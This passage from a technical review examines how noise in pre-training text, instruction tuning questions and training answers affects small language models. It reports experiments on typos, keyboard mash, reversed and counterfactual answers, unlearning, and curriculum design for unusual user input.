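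Noisy tuning did little harm to performance on ordinary questions. With worked examples in the prompt, no model lost more than 0.2 points on undamaged MMLU compared with clean tuning. Llama 8B's scores on undamaged BIG-Bench Hard varied more. They were 63.0, 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2 as the noisy share of its training rose from 0% to 100%. Because these scores swung by about three points with no clear pattern, differences of a few tenths are hard to trust.

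### Odd scores on the mathematics test

Alajrami and colleagues also tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but some of the published scores make no sense. After clean tuning, Qwen 7B scored 80.6 when no test instructions were damaged and 12.6 when a quarter were. Its score then rose as more were damaged, reaching 44.6 when all of them were.

Since the model scored 80.6 on undamaged questions and 44.6 on damaged ones, an even mixture of the two should score about halfway between. The reported scores are much closer to what the model would get if every undamaged question in the mixture counted as wrong:

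| Share of questions damaged | Reported score | Expected score | Expected if undamaged questions score zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.6 | 71.6 | 11.2 |
| 50% | 24.5 | 62.6 | 22.3 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 53.6 | 33.5 |
| 100% | 44.6 | 44.6 | 44.6 |

The other three models show roughly the same pattern, even before tuning, so the training can't be the cause. The cause is probably a fault in the scoring or in how the researchers assembled the mixed tests, but the paper doesn't explain the figures. The three mixed columns are best ignored. On the fully damaged test, fully noisy tuning raised Qwen 7B's score only from 44.6 to 45.1.

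### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, damaged the instructions far more severely. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written instructions and answers, and replaced each instruction with a string that people can hardly read.

A program makes each string by shuffling the words of the original and adding exclamation marks. It then tries many single-token changes, keeps the version from which several language models are most likely to reconstruct the original, and repeats. One sentence about a company's share price became a jumble of code fragments and pieces of German that still contained "stock", "Inc." and "20%".

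The researchers tuned three base models on these strings paired with the normal answers. A larger model then compared their replies to ordinary requests with those of the same base models tuned on readable instructions. The version tuned on unreadable text won 49.8% of the comparisons for Llama 3 8B, 47.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 52.2% for Llama 3 70B, where 50% would mean the two versions were equally good.

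To see how much the instructions contributed, Duan and colleagues also tuned models on LIMA's answers with random tokens or nothing at all in place of the instructions. These are the average scores on MixEval, a collection of ordinary questions:

| Instructions in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
| Unreadable | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
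| Empty | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |

The unreadable strings did better than empty or random ones, so they must have carried useful information. But Llama 3 8B reached 93% of its normal score with no instructions to learn from, and Gemma reached 96%. These two models could apparently do most of the task without instructions, so a win rate near 50% is less surprising for them.

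Alajrami and colleagues saw something similar when they tuned Llama 8B on instructions with all the words shuffled. The model did slightly better on ordinary reasoning and mathematics questions than after tuning on unshuffled instructions, though the differences were within about one standard deviation. They suggest that the model could infer the task from the text that came with the instruction.

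The LIMA experiment is also weak evidence about keyboard mash. Real mash has no original sentence behind it, unlike the experiment's unreadable strings, which NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025) compares to a "keyboard smash". Duan and colleagues got much worse results when they kept the original words out of the strings. Their random-token version is closer to mash, but it pairs nonsense with full, confident answers. That could teach a model to invent a request when it should ask what the user meant.

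A further experiment trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems in either readable or unreadable form, then tested them on new unreadable problems. They averaged 20.6% after readable training and 31.8% after unreadable training. This is good evidence that training on noise helps models handle noise of the same kind. The same search program produced the unreadable text for both training and testing, so the result doesn't show that the models would do better with typos.

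### Gains and costs in small models

Tao and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions with random character errors and clean answers, and compared it with the same model tuned on clean questions. One task was to sort news stories into four topics, and the other was to decide whether a film review was positive. The table shows accuracy as the damage to the test questions increased:

| Characters replaced | News, clean tuning | News, noisy tuning | Reviews, clean tuning | Reviews, noisy tuning |
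|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 68% | 90% | 87% |
| 5% | 68% | 65% | 85% | 83% |
| 10% | 67% | 69% | 79% | 77% |
| 15% | 63% | 69% | 81% | 76% |
| 20% | 62% | 67% | 71% | 68% |
| 30% | 46% | 59% | 57% | 62% |

Noisy tuning helped most when the text was barely readable. If 30% of characters are wrong, about 83% of five-letter words contain an error. When only 5% of characters were wrong, noisy tuning lowered accuracy on both tasks. Most people make fewer typing errors than that, and random letters are harder for models to read than realistic typos, so the big gains come from text that few users would type.

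Accuracy on clean reviews fell by three points, although the paper describes clean accuracy as essentially unchanged. In the same test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost four points on clean news stories but gained 19 on the most damaged reviews. Some of these differences could be chance. For example, after clean tuning, the small model did slightly better on reviews with 15% of characters replaced than on those with 10% replaced.

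Lighter noise seems to do less harm. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested typos in about 10% of the words in 20–40% of the training questions. Qwen2-0.5B scored between 94.0% and 94.2% on sentiment, compared with 94.4% after clean training. It gained 1.6 to 2 points on questions about a passage and changed by less than a point on translation. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, lost at most 0.6 points on any task and had one unexplained gain of more than eight points. Grammar errors in the questions also had little effect, while wrong answers did far more harm. All the test questions were clean, so these results don't show whether noisy training helps models handle noisy questions.

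The timing of the noise can matter more than the amount. When Tao and colleagues trained finished models on noisy text, accuracy on later tasks fell to almost zero. Much smaller adjustments to the models preserved their accuracy on clean text but improved their results on damaged reviews by only 5 to 8 points. Tao and colleagues recommend adding noise during instruction tuning instead. Bao and colleagues did make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model more robust by training it further on damaged text, so later training can work, but the resulting model also needs testing on ordinary questions.

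The best amount of noise also depends on how damaged the users' text is. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) imitated worn manuscripts by deleting, swapping and replacing Coptic letters, and left the French translations clean. Models trained with little or no noise did best on nearly clean text, while those trained with the most noise did best on heavily damaged text. The paper suggests 50% training noise as a general compromise.

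A simple calculation shows when the trade is worth making. Suppose noisy training costs $c$ points on clean messages and gains $g$ points on damaged ones. It raises average accuracy only if the share of damaged messages is greater than

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

On the film reviews, noisy tuning lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 3 points on clean text and raised it by 5 at the heaviest level of damage. More than 37.5% of messages would have to be that badly damaged for the gain to outweigh the loss. Few phone assistants receive anywhere near that share. A speech aid might, if its user often hits the wrong keys, but only a test on that person's own messages could show whether the training helps.

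## Noise in pre-training text and in the training answers

Most experiments on noisy training damage the question and leave the answer clean. Noise can also get into the text a model is trained to predict, because web pages contain garbage and the answers in a tuning set can be faulty. This noise is riskier because the model learns to produce it.

### Which tokens the model learns to write

A model practises writing only the tokens that count towards its loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

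$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the token at position $t$ counts and 0 if it doesn't. In pre-training every token counts. In instruction tuning, usually only the tokens of the reply do.

| Place of the damage | Example | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Teh captial of Frnace is Pairs | Writing damaged text |
| Question | Waht is teh captial of Frnace → Paris | Reading damaged text |
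| Answer | What is the capital of France? → siraP | Writing damaged answers |

If a developer makes the question's tokens count too, the model also practises writing the typos in the question.

### Random tokens in separate stretches

A little random text in pre-training does surprisingly little harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens of web text. They added random tokens in proportions of 1%, 5% and 20%, and made about 100 of these tokens more frequent than the rest, as in real garbage from the web. They describe the training data as a mixture:

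$$P^m = \alpha P^n + (1-\alpha)P^c$$

Here $P^c$ is the distribution of clean text, $P^n$ is the distribution of noise, and $\alpha$ is the share of noise. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a randomly picked piece of training text has a 5% chance of being noise.

The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20%. A GPT-2 model of this size typically has a loss of around 2.9, so a 1% rise would increase its perplexity from about 18.2 to 18.7. Part of the rise came from training on less clean text in the same number of steps, and the gap narrowed when the researchers compared models that had trained for equally long on clean text.

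The noise was in long stretches of its own, so a model could tell from the preceding tokens whether it was reading noise or English. Ru and colleagues assume that no context occurs in both, and show that the loss then splits into two parts:

$$L(P^m) = \alpha L(P^n) + (1-\alpha)L(P^c)$$

Learning about noise therefore needn't change the model's predictions for English. There is also very little to learn about noise, because if all of some 50,000 tokens are equally likely, the best a model can do is give each the same probability. In the experiment, the loss on the noise fell only very slowly.

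Accuracy didn't suffer either. On four text classification tests, the model trained on clean text averaged 71.2% and the one trained with 20% noise averaged 71.3%. The noisy models also predicted scientific papers and Wikipedia articles better than the clean one, which Ru and colleagues take as a possible sign of greater robustness. But all of these tests used clean text, and the study didn't measure how a model replies to nonsense.

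### Random tokens inside documents

Noise that is scattered through ordinary sentences should do more harm. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the tokens in every document is random. The next token could then be noise at any point, so a well-trained model has to reserve a share $\alpha$ of its probability for noise. A word that would have had a probability of $p$ gets only $(1-\alpha)p$, which raises the loss by $-\ln(1-\alpha)$. With a clean loss of 2.9, this gives:

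| Share of random tokens | Rise in loss, separate stretches (measured) | Rise in loss, scattered (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 20% | about 1% | 7.7% |

By this rough calculation, the same amount of noise costs about eight times as much when it is scattered.

Scattered noise can also make training fail. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into documents and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They repeated each setting 20 times with different random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss rose well above its lowest value and stayed there for at least 600 steps. No run on clean data diverged.

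None of the training runs for models with 540 million parameters diverged at 30% noise, but all of them did at 70%. Larger models diverged more often, and adding layers increased divergence more than widening them did. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in three of its 20 runs with only 5% noise.

The noise in these runs consisted of five different tokens. Training diverged less often when the researchers drew the noise from a larger set. This may be why Ru and colleagues, who used almost the whole vocabulary, saw no failures. Whether the five tokens were common or rare in normal text made almost no difference.

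Keyboard mash also uses few keys, and so probably few tokens, but no developer would fill a third of a training set with it. QK-layernorm, a known adjustment to the attention layers, prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise. It doesn't replace cleaning, though, because among the runs that stayed stable without it, more noise consistently meant worse predictions of clean text.

### A short synthetic stage before pre-training

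Developers can also prepare a model for noisy text before training it on any. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models briefly on artificial sequences and then on web text. The sequences came from 1,000 recurrent neural networks, an older type of network that processes one token at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier ones. The researchers set the networks' parameters at random and never trained them. The networks' output looks like noise, but each token depends in part on the tokens before it.

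During the main training, the researchers replaced some of the text sequences entirely with random tokens. These are the final losses on clean text for a model with 160 million parameters:

| Sequences replaced | Without synthetic stage | With synthetic stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.603 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.628 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.681 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.761 |

The synthetic stage helped most when the text was noisiest. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the stage used 65 million tokens and lowered the loss by 0.10 to 0.15. With 15% noise, the model then needed 49% less text (about 800 million fewer tokens out of 1.6 billion) to match the final loss of a model trained without the stage.

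Some of this gain is unrelated to noise, since the loss also fell when all the text was clean. Replacing half the sequences with noise also halves the amount of real text, and this caused most of the harm shown in the table. When the researchers trained the smaller model for twice as long with 50% noise, so that it trained on as much real text as the clean model, its loss was 3.656. That is 0.029 above the clean model's 3.627, down from a gap of 0.191.

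The structure of the artificial sequences matters. A first stage of extra web text helped less than one using the recurrent networks, and random tokens helped even less. Sequences that copied only which tokens tend to follow one another within stretches of up to three tokens gave almost no benefit. The benefit seems to come from learning to track dependencies over longer distances.

Guo and colleagues also looked at what the models attended to. Without the synthetic stage, a model increasingly used random tokens to predict other random tokens, as if the noise had a pattern. With it, this tendency was stronger at first but soon faded. The researchers recommend using the method alongside data cleaning, not in place of it.

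Their longest runs used under 2 billion tokens, while phone models train on trillions. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in longer runs, mainly with artificial sequences of matching brackets. The benefits persisted in runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and a 3-billion-parameter model needed at least 21 billion fewer tokens. The researchers attribute the gains to better retrieval of information from much earlier in the text. Their results support the efficiency gain, but they varied only the mixture of web text, code and mathematics and added no noise, so resistance to noise remains untested at that scale.

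In this research, "robustness" means only that noise in the training text does less harm to a model's predictions of clean text. A model could therefore gain from the synthetic stage and still answer nonsense such as "gpsn" by confirming a hotel booking.

### Grammatical nonsense

Tiny models can learn grammar from sentences that make no sense. *Learning syntax without semantics* (2026) describes models trained on text like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence without meaning. Winston and Kolter (2026) started from a corpus of 10 million words and systematically replaced the content words while preserving the grammar, according to *GPT-BERT (SAMBAL)*, their notes on the released models.

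These models did about as well as ones trained on the original text on two grammar benchmarks, BLiMP and SyntaxGym. BLiMP, for instance, tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair a higher probability. With little training text, a model with 5 million parameters matched one with 30 million trained on the same amount of ordinary text. The models trained on nonsense scored no better than chance on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, so the match must be in grammar rather than general ability.

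In tests, models trained on nonsense also tended to prefer a grammatical but absurd sentence, such as "The keys drink the door", to a plausible but ungrammatical one, such as "The keys unlocks the door". Ordinary models tended to prefer the plausible sentence.

The result fits the idea that a small model has limited capacity and can use more of it for grammar when it has no facts to store. However, the method offers little help with keyboard mash, which has no grammar to learn, and a phone assistant needs the knowledge that this training leaves out. Winston and Kolter didn't instruction-tune the models and don't intend them for use in products.

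### Reversed letters and reversed words

Damaged training answers affect models much more than random tokens in pre-training do. Scaria and colleagues studied 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They left all the questions clean and changed between 25% and 100% of the 11,265 answers. In one version they reversed the letters, so "The universe has no borders" became "sredrob on sah esrevinu ehT". In another they reversed the word order.

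When a quarter of the training answers had their letters reversed, average accuracy on the test questions fell to nearly zero. When the words were reversed instead, it was about 45%. The researchers put each reply back in normal order before marking it, so correct answers written backwards would have counted, but the models trained on reversed letters mostly failed to write them.

The tokenizer is a likely reason for the difference. Reversing the order of words leaves each word's tokens intact, but reversing the letters breaks them up. The small tokenizer that splits "hugs" into "hug" and "s" would split "sguh" into four single letters. To answer correctly, a model would have to spell every word backwards in tokens it has rarely seen together.

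Two models kept some accuracy when a quarter of the training answers were reversed letter by letter. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B still got 47% right and the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B got 25%, though both collapsed when the share was higher. Instruction tuning didn't consistently protect models, since the tuned version of the same Llama model scored 0.25%. Larger size didn't either, except that larger Qwen models handled reversed words better.

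Gemini 2.0 Flash, a larger model, classified nearly all the replies in this study as following the reversed pattern, even when only 25% of the training answers were reversed. This is puzzling, because a model that simply matched the training frequencies would reverse about one reply in four. If Gemini overestimated how many replies were reversed, the researchers would have turned some correct answers in normal English into gibberish by reversing them, and the real accuracy would be higher. The near-total failure at the 25% level is therefore less certain than the failure at higher levels.

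No developer would reverse answers on purpose, so the experiment is mainly a warning about systematic faults. A conversion error that garbles a quarter of the answers in the same way could spoil a small model, even if every question is intact.

### Wrong answers and the "capability curse"

Scaria and colleagues also trained models on fluent answers with the wrong content. Some were irrelevant, such as a cocktail recipe in reply to a question about space. Others were counterfactual, meaning they addressed the question but contradicted the facts. These tests used only instruction-tuned models.

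The models learned to give irrelevant answers only gradually. Average accuracy was still about 80% when a quarter of the training answers were irrelevant, and it fell step by step to zero as that share rose to 100%. The models learned much more readily to contradict the facts, and eventually did so in about 70% of their replies. At high levels of counterfactual training, accuracy was about 25%. Grammar stayed nearly perfect throughout, so a user could not tell from the style of the replies that something was wrong.

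Larger and more capable models learned to give counterfactual answers better, which the researchers call a "capability curse". This is plausible because contradicting the true answer convincingly requires some understanding of both the question and the answer. A weak model may fail to learn the pattern for the same reason it fails at ordinary questions. The curse does not apply to reversed answers.

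Phi-4 Mini, the most accurate model at the start, had the largest drop in accuracy, partly because its accuracy had the furthest to fall. But the larger models also followed the counterfactual pattern more often, which a high starting score doesn't explain.

### Unlearning the noise

Later training on clean answers can undo most of the damage. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2024), in *Can Small Language Models Learn, Unlearn, and Retain Noise Patterns?*, tuned four small models on clean answers, then on answers with reversed letters, then on the clean answers again. The table shows accuracy after each stage:

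| Model (parameters) | Clean | Then reversed letters | Then clean again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (1 billion) | 72.2% | 6.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen1.5 (1.8 billion) | 82.3% | 5.9% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 (2 billion) | 89.1% | 6.0% | 85.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 95.7% | 0.1% | 90.7% |

The models probably kept most of their knowledge during the noisy stage, because the roughly 11,000 clean answers in the last stage are unlikely to have retaught them so many facts. All four still ended 2.6 to 7 points below their first scores, and OLMo, the smallest, lost the most. Some of this loss may come from the extra rounds of training rather than the noise. When the last stage used a different set of clean answers, the scores were slightly higher, and Gemma's rose above its original level.

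The data used last in tuning usually had the greatest influence. Models tuned on reversed letters and then on reversed words scored between 42% and 70%, while those tuned in the opposite order scored below 9%.

OLMo also seems to have memorised the reversed text without learning the rule. After tuning on reversed letters alone, it reproduced 64% of a sample of its training answers but got only 2.7% of new questions right.

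Scaria and colleagues tested whether any trace of the noise remained by giving the retrained models five examples of reversed answers in the prompt, followed by a new question. The models answered correctly in the reversed style less than 4% of the time, which the researchers call effective forgetting.

But the models did much better than that before they had trained on any noise. After the first clean stage, they answered correctly in reversed word order 31% to 75% of the time when given five examples. After learning the pattern and then unlearning it, they did so at most 3.3% of the time. They had apparently lost an ability they started with, perhaps because the final stage taught them to answer normally whatever the prompt contained.

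### The case for clean data

The case for clean training answers is strong. Small models readily copy systematic faults, and correcting them takes another round of training, which may have side effects. Nothing in these experiments suggests that damaged answers help a model deal with damaged questions. The answer to a misspelt question should therefore be spelt correctly, and the reply to random keystrokes should be a normal sentence.

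The evidence on pre-training text is more mixed. Ru and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that low-quality data can reduce the amount of knowledge a model stores, sometimes by a factor of 20. Random tokens had no comparable effect in Ru and colleagues' own experiment, probably because they contain nothing worth storing, while advertisements, listings and repeated page headers have patterns that a model can learn. The same difference could explain why irrelevant answers did so little harm at first, since reversal is a rule that a model can learn, but no rule connects a question with an answer picked at random.

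By that reasoning, real keyboard mash might take up more of a small model's capacity than computer-generated random strings, because it has patterns. One result from Ru and colleagues points this way. When they drew the noise mostly from a narrow range of tokens, average accuracy on the classification tests fell by about 1.4 points in one of two setups, although the loss on clean text was lower than with ordinary random noise. In the other setup, accuracy hardly changed.

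Scaria and colleagues offer another argument for clean pre-training. Phi-2 was the only one of their four models that resisted several kinds of noise, and they attribute this to its carefully selected, textbook-like training data. After being tuned on counterfactual answers, it still got 92.6% of the test questions right, while the others got 34% to 36%. When they tuned it on Hindi answers in Latin letters, it kept answering in English.

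This is weak evidence, because Phi-2 differs from the other models in more than its data. Phi-2 did resist reversed letters, but it wrote strings of random words instead of normal answers. Phi-4 Mini, a later model from the same family that Microsoft also trained largely on filtered and synthetic text, had the largest drop from counterfactual answers in the 2025 study. The two studies used different counterfactual answers, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that selected data doesn't guarantee resistance.

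*Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) found that readability alone doesn't predict how well small models learn, so clean training text doesn't have to be simple. It doesn't have to be formal either, although automatic filters may favour formal writing. Guo and colleagues separated clean from noisy web pages by how well a 3-billion-parameter model could predict them. The noisy group contained bank directories and advertising, which a phone assistant doesn't need. But a forum thread full of typos, half-finished sentences and "ughhh" would probably be hard to predict too. A developer who wants a small model to understand such messages should check what the filter removes.

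## Designing a curriculum that covers unusual input

A curriculum is a plan for what data to train a model on, in what proportions and in what order. For keyboard mash, the designer has to decide whether to include any (coverage), whether it makes up one example in 50 or one in 400 (proportion), and whether to spread those examples throughout training or put them only near the end (order). Many researchers use "curriculum learning" to mean order alone, usually from easy text to hard. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) distinguishes static curricula, which fix the order in advance, from dynamic ones, which adjust it during training.

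For unusual input, which examples the training data includes, and in what proportions, probably matters more than their order, since no order can make up for missing examples. Much of the research on curricula has focused on order.

### The effect of order in small models

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained five models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens in four orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the text by the age at which people usually learn its words, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are, with low scores first. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on only the random and verb-variety orders.

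When the training data was in random order, the loss of models with up to 160 million parameters fell at first and then rose again late in training. Models trained on sorted data largely avoided the internal changes that accompanied this rise. The gap between random and sorted order had mostly closed at 410 million parameters, and the orders looked similar early in training, after only 10 to 60 billion tokens. Most phone models have at least 1 billion parameters, which is above the range where order clearly mattered.

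The effects on grammar were mixed. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 points on average, but didn't help at 410 million parameters. Reversing that order removed much of the gain, so the direction of sorting made some difference. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" by about 14 points. Sorting also changed the order of topics, because the frequency order put computer code early and general web pages late. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

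Elgaar and Amiri also noticed that the highest-scoring text included keyword lists and other degenerate material. A developer who sorts by a simple score may therefore unintentionally put most of the junk at one end of training.

Children hear simple speech first and complex speech later, which seems a natural order to copy. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, tried it with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They used real conversations with children and synthetic ones written by GPT-4, about 29 million words of each. They divided the text into age groups and trained on each group ten times before moving on. The table shows accuracy on a grammar test:

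| Training text | Youngest first | Oldest first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 75.6% | 77.6% | 76.9% |
| Synthetic conversations | 78.2% | 77.7% | 79.5% |

The differences are about as large as those between repeated runs, and "youngest first" never scored highest. The choice of text mattered more. In a separate comparison with ordinary training, a mixture of speech, stories and encyclopedia articles reached 82.9%, against 78.3% for the real conversations. Shuffling the lines within each real conversation lowered the score from 78.3% to 77.3%. The drop is small, but it is a reason to keep an "aaaargh" together with the messages before it.

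Charpentier and colleagues report that curriculum learning was again the most popular approach in the 2025 BabyLM competition, but the most effective entries instead changed the model's architecture or the way it trained.

Some experiments do show a benefit from ordering the training data. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that an ordered run had used before its best point, shuffled it and trained a model on it. That model beat one trained on a random sample of all the data, so part of the gain came from leaving out the hardest text. The model trained on the same data in order did better still.

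### Why simple text works, and what it leaves out

TinyStories is a collection of synthetic children's stories that use only words young children know. Models with a few million parameters can write coherent stories after training on it, which some researchers have attributed to the easy language. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested this by generating two sets of stories from the same template, one with a child's vocabulary and one with words from a graduate entrance exam. They trained models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters on each set.

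Hard words did not stop a 33-million-parameter model trained on the adult stories from continuing similar stories about as coherently as Llama 3.1 70B, as judged by a language model. The repetitiveness of the training text predicted success much better than its readability did. Both synthetic sets contained far fewer distinct short word sequences than web text does, so a tiny model had less to learn.

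The drawback of that regularity is that coherence fell sharply when the prompts came from a different data set, except between the two nearly identical sets of children's stories. A toy trained this way could seem fluent in a demonstration but become incoherent when a child types something that isn't the start of a story. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick didn't try training on a mixture of data sets, which might reduce the problem.

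Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai (2025), in *TinyHelen's First Curriculum*, went further toward clean text. Their rule was "no noise, low complexity". They had GPT-4 rewrite about 100 million tokens of web pages, books, conversations and other text, using simple grammar and the 2,000 most common words. For web pages, they told it to drop advertisements, links and formatting. About 71 million tokens remained.

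Models with about 14 million parameters did better on a set of language tasks when trained on the rewritten text than on the longer original. On a scale from 0 to 1, a Llama-style model scored 0.68 instead of 0.56, and a BERT-style model scored 0.86 instead of 0.73. But Yang and colleagues had simplified the test questions in the same way as the training text. The result supports using clean data to teach clean language, but it doesn't show how these models would handle misspelled input such as "waht time".

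They also tried a dynamic curriculum with a 1-million-parameter model. It began with the easiest 5% of the text and added another 5% whenever the model's error on separate test text rose. When a larger model's loss was used to rank the text by difficulty, the small model reached its best score after about 1,500 steps, 500 fewer than with ordinary random training. This method would leave keyboard mash until last because it is hard to predict, but would introduce text from a held-down key near the start because it is very easy to predict.

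A developer could both remove noise and add it, by pre-training on fairly clean text and then including damaged requests paired with clean replies during instruction tuning.

### What real projects have tried

Few published designs aim at unusual input, and several of the closest are hobby projects.

| Design | Parameters | Type of project | Test on unusual input |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinkyBrain | 31 million | Hobby | None reported |
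| Tiny Interjection Model | 4 billion | Early hobby work | 40 cases about timing and interruptions |
| EmoLoom-2B | 1.8 billion | Research | None; ordinary emotional text |
| GuppyLM | 8.7 million | Hobby, educational | None reported |
| TinyHelen | 1 and 14 million | Research | None; simplified text |

TinkyBrain is meant for speech aids used by people who cannot speak. *TinkyBrain 31M*, by its developer SMLBuilder, describes a curriculum of 14 stages "from babbling to full conversation", built from 70 files on subjects such as greetings, feelings, food and safety. Training adds one file at a time and makes up to 100 passes over everything added so far. SMLBuilder says the model never forgets its early lessons, but gives no test results.

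Keeping the old files in the mixture is a sensible precaution against forgetting, but it makes the proportions very uneven. If all the files were the same size and no stage stopped early, the model would go through the first file 7,000 times and the last one 100 times. The first file would make up 2.8% of all the training and the last one 0.04%, so a file of keyboard mash added at the end would have little effect.

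The Tiny Interjection Model decides when a chat assistant should speak. In *Teaching a Tiny Model When to Shut-Up*, jeremysoojk describes tuning Qwen3 4B to choose whether to wait, respond, interject or continue. A much larger Qwen model wrote the conversations, which include interruptions, incomplete thoughts, corrections and requests split over several messages. They were then checked automatically for duplicates, placeholder text and an uneven mix of actions. Of the 702 approved examples, 598 were used for training and 104 for validation.

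After tuning on an earlier set of 500 examples, the model chose the right action in 37 of 40 separate test cases (92.5%). It was much worse at the content of the accompanying message, often losing a name, date or instruction. Content accuracy was 46.9% with the 500 examples and 68.8% with the full set. Those percentages are consistent with 15 and 22 correct answers out of 32, a difference of about seven cases. The developer made all this in under two days. The results suggest that a small model can learn the timing of broken messages from a few hundred examples, but the evidence is limited, and the task does not include random keystrokes.

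EmoLoom-2B has the most explicit schedule. Li and colleagues trained it on two collections of emotional text and aimed for broad coverage early and consolidation later. At each step, the chance of drawing from source $s$ is

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{w_s/(c_s T)}}{\sum_r e^{w_r/(c_r T)}}$$

where $w_s$ is the source's target weight, $c_s$ reflects the model's recent uncertainty on it, and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during training. Suppose the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and both values of $c$ stay at 1. At a temperature of 1, the smaller source supplies 35% of the examples. At 0.2, it supplies 5%.

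This schedule could work poorly for rare input. A source of keyboard mash with a weight of 0.02 would supply 28% of the examples at a temperature of 1 but 0.8% at 0.2. The model would see many of these examples early, then have most of the run to forget what it learned from them. Li and colleagues tested the schedule only on ordinary comments and conversations, which wouldn't reveal this problem.

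GuppyLM is a small language model that plays a fish. According to arman-bd's *GuppyLM*, it learned from 60,000 synthetic conversations on 60 topics, with roughly 16,000 different replies generated from about 60 templates. The developer says it mostly can't handle unknown queries because a model this small has so little capacity. Gaps in the topics also contribute to the problem. The developer deliberately ignored capital letters, and when a user typed "HELLO", the model replied "i don't know what it means but it's mine".

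### A worked design

Suppose a developer is tuning a 2-billion-parameter phone assistant on 80,000 pairs of requests and replies. Ordinary typos don't need a separate category, because the right reply is the same as for the clean request. The developer can add typos to some of the ordinary requests and leave the replies unchanged. In the instruction-tuning experiments on larger models, adding noise to between 25% and 100% of the examples did little harm, though lighter noise is safer for a small model.

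The remaining kinds of input need a different sort of reply. This plan has eight, with 200 examples of each:

| Input | Source of examples | Suitable reply | Look-alike to answer normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | New stems with real endings | Say the word is unfamiliar and ask where it came from | What is a gongoozler? |
| Invented name | Parts of real names, checked against a register | Say the name is unfamiliar and give no details | What is ramipril for? |
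| Keyboard mash | People mashing phones and keyboards | Ask what the user meant | Is "qwerty" a good password? |
| Held key | One character repeated 50 to 2,000 times | Ask whether a key got stuck | Type a row of 20 dashes |
| Cut-off request | Real requests, cut before the key detail | Ask for the missing detail | Remind me to eat |
| Message with two readings | Real requests without their small words | Offer both readings | Weather Leeds tomorrow |
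| Emotional sound | Typed sounds with the earlier messages | Respond to the feeling | How do you spell "argh"? |
| Garbled call for help | Messages that clinicians write and check | Ask what is happening and mention urgent help | help i cant pick a film haha |

A larger model can write many of the requests, but people should supply the keyboard mash, because human mash has patterns that random strings lack. It should come from different keyboards and languages. Each emotional sound needs some conversation before it, or the model can't distinguish delight from panic.

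The replies take more work to write than the inputs because they need to vary. If all 200 keyboard-mash examples end in "Sorry, I didn't understand that", the model is trained on that sentence 200 times in every pass through the data, while most other replies appear once. The model could then start giving that reply to any difficult input.

Yang and colleagues saw something like this in a 14-million-parameter model. When uncertain, it tended to give general replies that began "As an AI, I do not have the capability". The test consisted of ordinary questions, so many of these abstentions were probably needless. They still helped the model score highest of the four versions tested, with 4.1 out of 15, because the others sometimes produced incoherent strings instead. A developer relying on that score would therefore have chosen the model that tended to abstain.

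Using dozens of wordings would reduce the risk, especially if the reply depends on the conversation. After "Shall I book the table?", a suitable reply to keyboard mash is "Was that a yes?" At the start of a chat, a suitable reply might be "That looks like a slip of the keys. What can I do for you?" Every version should be short and ask at most one question.

### Look-alike messages

The last column of the table prevents a shortcut. If every training message that contains a run of neighbouring keys leads to a request for clarification, the model can learn to react to the keys and ignore the rest of the sentence. With $n_m$ messages of mash and $n_o$ ordinary messages that contain similar strings, the share of such messages that call for clarification is

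$$\frac{n_m}{n_m+n_o}$$

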